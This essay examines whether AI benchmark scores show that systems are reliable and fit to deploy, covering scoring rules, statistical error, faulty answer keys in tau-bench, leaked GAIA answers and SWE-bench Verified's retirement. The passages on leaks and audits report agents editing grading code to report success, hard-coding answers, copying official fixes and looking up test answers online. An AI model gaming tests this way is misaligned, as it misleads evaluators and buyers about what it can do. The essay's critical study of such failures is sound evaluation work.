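# Whether AI benchmark scores show that a system is reliable, explainable and fit to deploy

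## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to check whether a new version of a model improves on the old one. Companies publish the results in launch announcements, and buyers and regulators use them to compare systems they do not have time to study closely. The result is usually a single number, such as 97%. People tend to infer several different things from that number, so it is harder than it looks to tell which conclusions it supports.

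### How a test item becomes a score

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer key, the list of correct answers that the testers keep from the model, gives 4.

The testers send the picture and the question to a model, with no further instructions and no access to web search or code. They do this six times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently on each attempt. Software then removes the model's reasoning and keeps only the visible reply. A second language model judges each reply. It receives the question, the reply and the answer from the key, and returns yes or no. If five of the six replies are right, the item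 scores five sixths. The average over all 544 items is the system's accuracy. Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right, usually measured from one attempt at each. It is the most common metric, or rule for turning marked answers into a number. The last step is to rank the models by score on a public leaderboard.

Other benchmarks score answers differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks commercial models, sets out its rules in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It instructs models to end each multiple-choice reply with a line such as "Answer: B". A program searches for that line, tries several looser patterns if it finds nothing, and takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, from RLHF Book, describes an alternative that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, with no written reply. This suits models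 that are not capable enough to answer in a consistent format. For programming tasks, automatic tests replace the answer key, and an attempt typically counts as correct only if it passes every test.

The choice of metric also reflects a view about which mistakes matter, as two defensible scoring rules from Artificial Analysis show. Its test of factual knowledge subtracts points for wrong answers but leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer, so a model that guesses freely can have high accuracy and a poor score. In its test of office automation, a model gets no points for a task if it breaks one of the task's prohibitions, however much of the work it finished.

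Items that take many steps also need a harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. The harness affects the result, and so do more basic settings. Artificial Analysis and the data company Surge AI both run the same 100 tasks on long professional documents. Surge AI gives the model the raw file, whereas Artificial Analysis extracts the text and adds page images, and the two use different judges. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, found that its average over 16 runs of a model differed from other testers' figures. It attributed the difference to settings but could not identify the exact cause, because testers often do not report their prompt or their temperature (how much randomness they allow in the model's choice of words).

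Many leaderboards merge several benchmarks into one figure. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of nine benchmarks, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. The index includes accuracies, rates of invented answers and ratings from head-to-head comparisons, so a point on it does not correspond to any particular number of solved tasks.

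Benchmarks also become less useful over time, partly because of saturation, which occurs when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *PhysicsBench* (2026) recounts that models passed the scores of non-expert humans within a year on GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks from 2018. A harder successor called SuperGLUE followed. Artificial Analysis recently dropped 30 of the 70 problems in a physics test from its index because seven leading models had solved them all in all five attempts.

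The other cause is contamination, which means that test items or their answers reach the model in training or during the test. It is hard to rule out when companies train models on much of the internet. Kelly and colleagues therefore published only 112 of their 544 questions. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has begun to offer tests on data that it does not release. A model with the right tools can also find an answer during a test, so Artificial Analysis gives zero to any coding attempt that its scanner flags for looking up the solution.

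### The six claims

Someone who moves from a benchmark score to a decision to use the system is relying, usually without spelling them out, on the following claims:

1. The score correctly records the system's performance on the items.
2. That performance shows the ability that the benchmark names, such as reasoning or language understanding.
3. The system exercises this ability every time.
4. People can check the system's reasons for its answers.
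5. The performance carries over to real use.
6. An institution may therefore rely on the system.

Psychologists call the ability in claim 2 a construct. Nobody can observe a construct such as reasoning directly, so a test can only give evidence of it. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

The first two claims differ considerably. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The wider figure is more uncertain because the benchmark could have contained other questions, and NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Answering similar questions is still much narrower than reasoning. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor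 in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a high score can be read as a sign of broader competence only if the model did not train on the test items and has learned the concept they are about. His example of a model that fails the second condition is an image classifier that recognizes cows far more readily on grass than on a beach.

But suppose both claims hold. A model scored 97% on easy picture questions like the one about the mugs, the marking was sound, and the model can count things in pictures. A café owner wants to connect it to a camera and use it to spot coffees that have gone cold.

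An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model will count correctly every time. A model that always gets the same 97 items out of 100 right and the other three wrong has an accuracy of 97%, and so does a model with a 3% chance of error on every item. If each model attempts every item four times, the first gets all four attempts right on 97 items, while the second does so on only about 89 (0.97⁴ is roughly 0.885). Kelly and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. The five best models they tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but when given four attempts at each of four closely related versions of a question, they got all sixteen right only 85.8% of the time on average.

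The owner also can't learn from the score whether to trust the model's account of how it counted. The software discarded the working before the judge saw the reply, so a model that overlooked one cold mug and wrongly included a steaming one would still have answered 4 and received full marks. Grading only the final answer is common practice. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions, asks the model for an explanation and a level of confidence along with its answer, but the judge is instructed to consider only whether the final answers match. The explanations may be good, but the accuracy figure contains no evidence about them.

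The café also has dim corners, and customers' elbows get in the way. None of the benchmark's 48 counting questions came from the owner's camera. The model might do very well there, but the only way to find out is to try it. A model can score well on benchmarks and still fall short at useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. The trial covers only one workplace and one standard, but it provides the sort of evidence that is needed for claim 5 and that a benchmark score doesn't supply.

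Even if all the other claims were true of a system, it might not be good enough (claim 6), because how good it has to be depends on the consequences of a mistake.

### From shared tests to "general" benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks back to computer purchasing. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation produced reports that compared machines on standard tasks, so that customers didn't have to weigh up every feature, and by 1976 the US government was using such tests in its purchasing. The paper traces the modern form to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Competitors built systems for the same task using the same public training data, and a referee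 scored the entries. The framework was partly meant to answer the criticism that the field preferred glamorous theories to actual performance. It also let researchers who had been getting results twice a year test an idea every hour.

The rest of machine learning adopted the recipe. Its great success was ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs with an annual competition from 2010 to 2017, which was central to that decade's advances in image recognition. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and points out how odd ImageNet's success was. Researchers put the test set on the internet and competed on it for years, although statistical theory required them to keep it locked away.

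By 2021 people were using benchmarks to claim much more than that a system transcribed speech well. The creators of GLUE and SuperGLUE said they tested general-purpose language understanding, and people treated progress on ImageNet as progress toward visual intelligence in general. Raji and colleagues objected, and took their title from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Much of their case concerns how the benchmarks' tasks and data were chosen. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and cut them to eight or nine, mainly on practical grounds such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. ImageNet took its categories from a database of English words built for another purpose. About 45% of its images came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

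Raji and colleagues also worried about what companies did with the scores. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model had beaten human performance on SuperGLUE and called this a milestone toward general AI. To explain why a percentage alone is a poor guide, Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who says that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, but someone sorting mushrooms to eat wants 99% or better.

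Taken alone, the museum comparison would count against every exam, since all exams are finite, and nobody rejects the driving test because it leaves out most roads. A small sample can represent a large domain if someone has defined the domain and sampled it systematically. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (2021) makes a stronger case with its evidence that nobody had done this for GLUE or ImageNet. The paper recommends keeping benchmarks for narrow, well-specified tasks and using audits and error analysis to cover the rest. A review of 445 benchmarks and a European meta-review have since pursued related complaints.

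Artificial Analysis' current index includes neither GLUE nor ImageNet and leans toward practical tasks such as repairing software. Researchers still try to measure something general, however. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a test of "general agentic capabilities", roughly the ability to carry out long tasks independently, on which the best model scores 12%. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The selection criterion is explicit, which GLUE's was not, but it is based on where AI will earn the most money and doesn't settle what a general capability is.

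### The case for benchmarks

The modest argument for benchmarks is that they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. Nguyen adds that a benchmark gives a field a common target. Once performance is a number, researchers can compare methods directly, refine those that raise the score and drop the others, without the disputes over interpretation that surrounded the Turing test.

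Hardt concedes the critics' complaints about gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, but argues that benchmarks still rank models reliably. Models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on other image collections too. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

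If that is right, it is a problem for anyone relying on the six claims, because a ranking only compares models with each other. The café owner could use it to choose between two models, but not to decide whether either is good enough to use.

The defense is also weaker for language models than it was for image classifiers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data, and companies now train on whatever data they can collect. A worse model may rank higher because it was trained more for the test. Hardt thinks this problem can be solved by giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. He is less hopeful about leaderboards that merge many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest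 ones.

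## Whether the score is correct: chance, faulty items and leaked answers

Rankings and accuracy figures both depend on the first of the six claims, that the score correctly records how the system did on the items. This claim is probably the easiest of the six to check, but audits of three popular agent benchmarks since late 2025 have found serious faults in a large share of the tasks.

### How much of a score is chance

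A model that scores 80% might have scored a little more or less on different questions of the same kind. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. If the items are a random sample from a larger pool, about 95% of such samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

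A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way. On 26 items the margin is about 15 points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%, though the formula is only rough for a test this small. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Running the model five times on each item helps only partly, because it averages out the luck of each attempt but not the luck of which 26 items are in the test.

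Comparisons between two models are more precise if both answer the same items. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 right and model B gets 385, a lead of three points. If they had taken separate tests of 500 items each, the margin on the difference would be about 5 points, and A's lead could easily be luck. On a shared test, items that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap, so luck matters only on the items that just one of them gets right. Let b be the number of items that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of items on the test. If b is 25 and c is 10, the margin is about 2.3 points, so A's true lead is probably between 0.7 and 5.3 points.

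How much this helps depends on how often the models agree. If b were 70 and c were 55, A would still lead by three points, but the margin of error would be 4.4 points, so the lead would be uncertain again.

These steps are not difficult, but few researchers take them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

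### Wrong answer keys in tau-bench

The standard error does not account for marking errors. A wrong answer key pushes the score in the same direction every time, and a bigger test with the same proportion of errors does not reduce this bias.

The AI company Sierra built tau-bench to test whether AI agents can do customer service. Agents are systems that act through software tools over many steps. In each test, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records in a simulated database. A program then compares the final database with the expected one. The airline version has 50 tasks.

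Researchers at Amazon checked the expected outcomes against the policy and found errors (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *SABER*). In one task, a passenger complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key listed tickets for the wrong people. Under a third, a booking with no checked bags passed but the same booking with three free bags failed, although both were acceptable.

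*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 faulty tasks among the 50 in this audit. Their group at Princeton University found that every agent was more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists accuracies of up to 58.8% on all 50 tasks, and Princeton's *Benchmark* listing gives a best figure of 83.1% on the 26 sound ones. If the same agent earned both figures, it passed about a third of the faulty tasks.

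Calibration, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right, also improved, and more noticeably than the other aspects of reliability the group measured. Faulty answer keys can make a well-calibrated agent look wildly overconfident. If an agent is 90% confident on every task and really does get 90% of them right, but the key marks it wrong on all 24 faulty tasks, its recorded accuracy is about 47%. Rabanser and colleagues still found most agents severely overconfident on the sound tasks.

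Cuadron and colleagues also corrected the tasks, and then tested three models on both versions. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original order meant little, because the three models were within six points of each other and the margin of error for 50 tasks at around 50% accuracy is 14 points. GPT-5's corrected lead of 20 points over Qwen3-Thinking is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions, because the Amazon team also rewrote vague requests, such as a customer's request to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had two.

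A second audit used a different method and found a similar number of faulty tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones, then checked each by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The team learned of the Amazon audit only after finishing its own, so comparing the two is a fair test of how well such audits agree. They gave the same verdict on 41 tasks and disagreed on nine, so which 26 tasks count as sound is a matter of judgment.

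Faulty marking can also make scores too high. On 24 airline tasks in tau2-bench, a later version, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, as it should when the agent ought to refuse a request. *Veritas* (2026) notes that the grader therefore gives an agent that does nothing the same score as one that handles the task correctly.

### Leaked answers

Contamination can make a score wrong even when every answer is marked correctly. The risk of leaks during the test has grown now that many benchmarks give agents a web browser and access to files.

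The Princeton group ran into this with GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three routes by which agents could reach the answers:

- **The task file.** Each question came in a file that also held the correct answer, for the convenience of the grading software. The harness passed the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder where the whole file was stored. The group removed the answers from the files.
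- **The file path.** Some questions have attachments, and the path to each one included the words "gaia-benchmark". An agent that read the path could work out that it was taking a well-known test. The group took the name out of the path.
- **The web.** Copies of GAIA are online, and in many cases agents went straight to one and looked up the answers. The group could not simply switch off the web, since many of the questions need it, so it blocked the common sites that host copies.

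The first two fixes look complete. The third blocks only the sites on its list, and anyone can post a new copy elsewhere.

While looking for leaks, the group also found faults that had lowered agents' scores. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because software was missing, and agents could read files but not write them. The old GAIA scores were therefore too high in some places and too low in others, and nobody could have worked out the net effect from the scores alone.

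Leaks can also come from the testers' own materials. In December 2025 Princeton's public leaderboard withdrew all of its tau-bench results for one agent. According to the university's *TAU-bench Airline*, the file of worked examples given to the agent contained test items.

More generally, agents can pass benchmarks without doing the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents edited the grading code to report success, returned answers written directly into a program, or found the official fix for a bug in the project's later history. Some of these take skill, but not the skill the test was meant to measure. They also collected errors that made scores too low. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the grader was too strict about numerical answers and understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

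### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, had all of these problems. The original version, from 2023, took real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests from the project then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken.

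Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI paid for software engineers to review them. The engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people judging each one independently, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 13, 2024) presented the result as a more reliable test of real-world software skill. Scores on it became a standard figure in model launches.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to stop too. Progress had slowed by then, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

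OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task is to improve how a tool called pylint handles type hints, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if its author chose another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not mention. One task from a mathematics library describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

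The 59.4% is a share of the problems that a strong model found hard, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%, so a leading model at 80.9% could legitimately gain only about 3 more percentage points.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. All three could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

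This is strong evidence that these tasks were in the models' training data, but much weaker evidence of how much this inflated their scores. OpenAI says models are more likely to solve problems they were trained on, though it published no estimate of how many points this adds.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. It retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers then judged 200 of those broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which could be low because neither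 group reviewed the tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the supervised agents judged broken. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

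When OpenAI retracted its support for SWE-Bench Pro, it named no successor and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. The old benchmarks were still around as of November 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still describes runs on 484 of its problems. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published coding scores in the spring and acknowledged signs of memorization in footnotes. Companies were also reporting results on their own private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

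### Can better benchmarks fix this?

These are largely ordinary bugs that people can fix. The Amazon team corrected the airline tasks, and the Princeton group removed the answers from the GAIA files. Not every error matters much, either. *D3-Gym* (2026) reports that correcting 12 tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, changed most models' results by only one or two tasks.

SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired version. Three engineers had approved every problem in it, but at least 82 were faulty. Many faults are hard to see until a capable model writes a correct answer and is marked wrong, so auditors often start from the tasks that good models fail. This is efficient but one-sided. It finds answer keys that reject right answers, but it can miss tests that accept wrong ones, because a wrong answer that passes looks like a success.

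*SWE-ABS* (2026) rechecked solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified by adding stricter tests. The four leading agents lost between 12 and 16.6 points. The first-place agent dropped to fifth and the third-place agent to eighth, so their rankings depended on how thorough the tests were. Extra tests can also fail correct solutions by requiring something the task never asked for, so the lower scores aren't necessarily the correct ones.

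Kirgis and colleagues think better design will never be enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. They want testers to read the logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. This would catch an agent that downloads the answers, even if nobody had thought to block the site. The reading is slow, and language models can do only part of it. When the team asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the faulty airline tasks, the models caught nearly all of the 25 that human reviewers had identified, but they flagged 35 and 33 tasks in total, respectively.

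Other proposals call for disclosure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks testers to publish each model's response to each item, and offers a collection of more than 10 million such responses as a start. Anyone could then spot an item that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with an account of who reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the testers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, testers would report a second score for that part. Ganhotra would hold companies' private benchmarks to the same standard, and complains that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task.

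Publishing a benchmark's items and answers makes errors in them easier to find, but the next model may then train on them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access. A company could also publish most of Ganhotra's audit trail, including how many items it threw out and why, without releasing the items it kept.

Repairing a benchmark doesn't reduce the effect of chance on its scores, and removing tasks can increase it. Dropping the faulty airline tasks left 26, on which the two most accurate agents scored 83.1% and 80.8%. That 2.3-point gap is less than the value of one task, and each score has a margin of error of about 14 points. Adding new tasks would reduce the margin, but writing them takes far more work than deleting bad ones.

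A correct score can also leave out differences that matter to a buyer. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of their sound airline tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed about the same share of tasks on all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

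## Whether a test measures the ability it names

A benchmark score shows only how many items the model answered correctly, even if the answer key is sound, nothing has leaked, and there are enough items that luck matters little. Claim 2 makes the further claim that the model answered them by using the ability in the benchmark's name, such as reasoning.

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems written as short stories, shows how a score can depend on more than the ability a test is meant to measure. Its creators offered it as a way to probe the informal reasoning of language models. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model also has to understand the story and do the arithmetic. It can fail because it multiplies badly, or pass because it remembers a similar problem from training. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid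 as a test of grade-school mathematics, but are more cautious about the much bigger claim that it tests logical reasoning.

Psychologists describe two faults that reduce a test's construct validity, or how well it measures the ability it names. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability, as GSM8K leaves out legal argument when it is used to test reasoning. Construct irrelevance means that something outside the ability affects the score, as skill at multiplication does on GSM8K.

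### Three theories of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three theories of validity and considers how each would apply to language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the oldest of these accounts in 1955. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so they would define it by its relations to other things. A theory of reasoning might include the claims that good reasoners can continue number sequences and solve syllogisms, that they tend to have good working memory, and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of lawful relations a nomological network. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit the pattern the network predicts.

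Freiesleben turns this into four steps for an AI benchmark:

1. **Write down the network before writing any items.** Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top.
2. **Build a test for each narrow task.** One task might be to continue sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Each test needs content validity, which means that its items and scoring rule represent the task fairly. Two independently built tests of the same task should also agree.
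3. **Combine and compare.** A weighted average of the task scores gives the reasoning score. Researchers then check, across many models, whether it rises and falls with the scores for other abilities as the network predicts.
4. **Settle any conflicts between the theory and the data.**

Some studies suggest that language models can reason very well despite very poor working memory, contrary to what theories of human abilities predict. The tests may be bad, or reasoning may work differently in language models, and the correlations alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature and because changing the theory's account of how abilities relate would change what "reasoning" means. That is a sensible default, but it could lead researchers to dismiss evidence that a theory of human abilities doesn't fit machines.

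Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test score, not of the test or the score itself. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a score has to state it and defend every assumption that leads to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is the set of assumptions and I is the inference. The user of a benchmark states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against each one, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

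Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to the claim that lower error rates on ImageNet showed progress at classifying images in general. The claim requires generalising in three steps, from the test photographs to similar ones, then to other image collections, and then to image classification as such. The second step fails for accuracy figures but holds fairly well for rankings of models, as Hardt also argues. The third depends on what the benchmark counts as success. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels but only one official label, so the competition accepted an answer if the official label was among a model's five guesses. A model could therefore get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its other four guesses were tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. More data would not reveal this problem, because it concerns the meaning of the task. Freiesleben and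 Zezulka end up defending a narrower claim about rankings.

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter theory in 2004, under which a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature is real and makes the liquid rise. To show the same for a reasoning benchmark, researchers would have to find whatever does the reasoning inside a model and show that it produces the scores. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. Freiesleben thinks these results are too fragmentary to establish that an ability as broad as reasoning exists inside a model in Borsboom's sense.

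Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's theory for now because Borsboom's requires more than anyone can currently show, and Messick and Kane's gives little help in defining reasoning. Kane himself accepts that inferences about abstract abilities typically need an underlying network. Borsboom's objection to networks is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that if a real ability causes the scores, it should also produce the right correlations. This makes the correlations at most a necessary condition for validity, so they are more useful for identifying bad tests than for confirming good ones.

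### What benchmark authors report

Whichever theory is right, anyone who publishes a benchmark should say what it is meant to measure and give some reason to think its items measure that. Bean and colleagues checked how often this happens. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that were off topic, tested no models or needed sound or video, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered a set of questions about the construct, the items, the scoring and the article's claims.

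About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the construct, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Roughly 59% of the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none.

Test items were often poorly chosen too. In 12.3% of cases the researchers relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking items from whatever dataset was to hand. The article gives 27.0% in one place as the share that used it partly and in another as the share that used it at all, so the total is either 27% or about 39%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk using AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark made from those questions won't show how well a model calculates with harder numbers.

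Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar constructs. Only 16% used statistical tests, which is the figure Ulurmak and Kurban cite.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential.

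*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the same review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". The charge of overselling seems fair, but "useless" doesn't follow, because a test can be good or bad whether or not its authors justified it. Bean and colleagues studied what authors wrote about their benchmarks, but finding out what the benchmarks measure requires comparing the scores.

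### Do tests with the same label agree?

The standard comparison checks for convergent validity, which means that tests of the same construct agree with one another, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different constructs agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) illustrates both with mathematics benchmarks. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. But if MATH agrees just as closely with a geography quiz, there is no reason to attribute its scores to mathematical skill in particular, since they might reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

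Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this comparison on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Psychologists usually compare a new test with an established one, but hardly any AI benchmarks have been validated, so the team compared whole groups of benchmarks instead. They gave each benchmark one of eleven labels, based mainly on its authors' description or an existing classification. Four labels covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and seven covered aspects of safety, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

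Each model then answered up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. The team dropped eight benchmarks, which left 48. On four of the eight, the best models barely differed from the average ones, and on the other four, the required answer format had distorted the rankings. In one of those four, the instructions called for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

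For every pair of benchmarks, the team calculated how similarly they ranked the models. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If two benchmarks rank four models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

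Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other, but they agreed just as well with capability benchmarks that had a different label. Excluding summarization, which was distinct from the other labels, the average correlation was the same within labels as between them, to two decimal places. Knowing that two tests are both labeled "reasoning", rather than one "reasoning" and the other "knowledge", therefore doesn't help predict how well they agree.

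The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that tests with the same label often disagreed. The average correlation between benchmarks sharing a label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many pairs of refusal or bias tests had correlations near or below zero. A developer could choose a bias benchmark on which its model ranks well, even though another bias benchmark might rank the same model near the bottom.

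### One ability or two?

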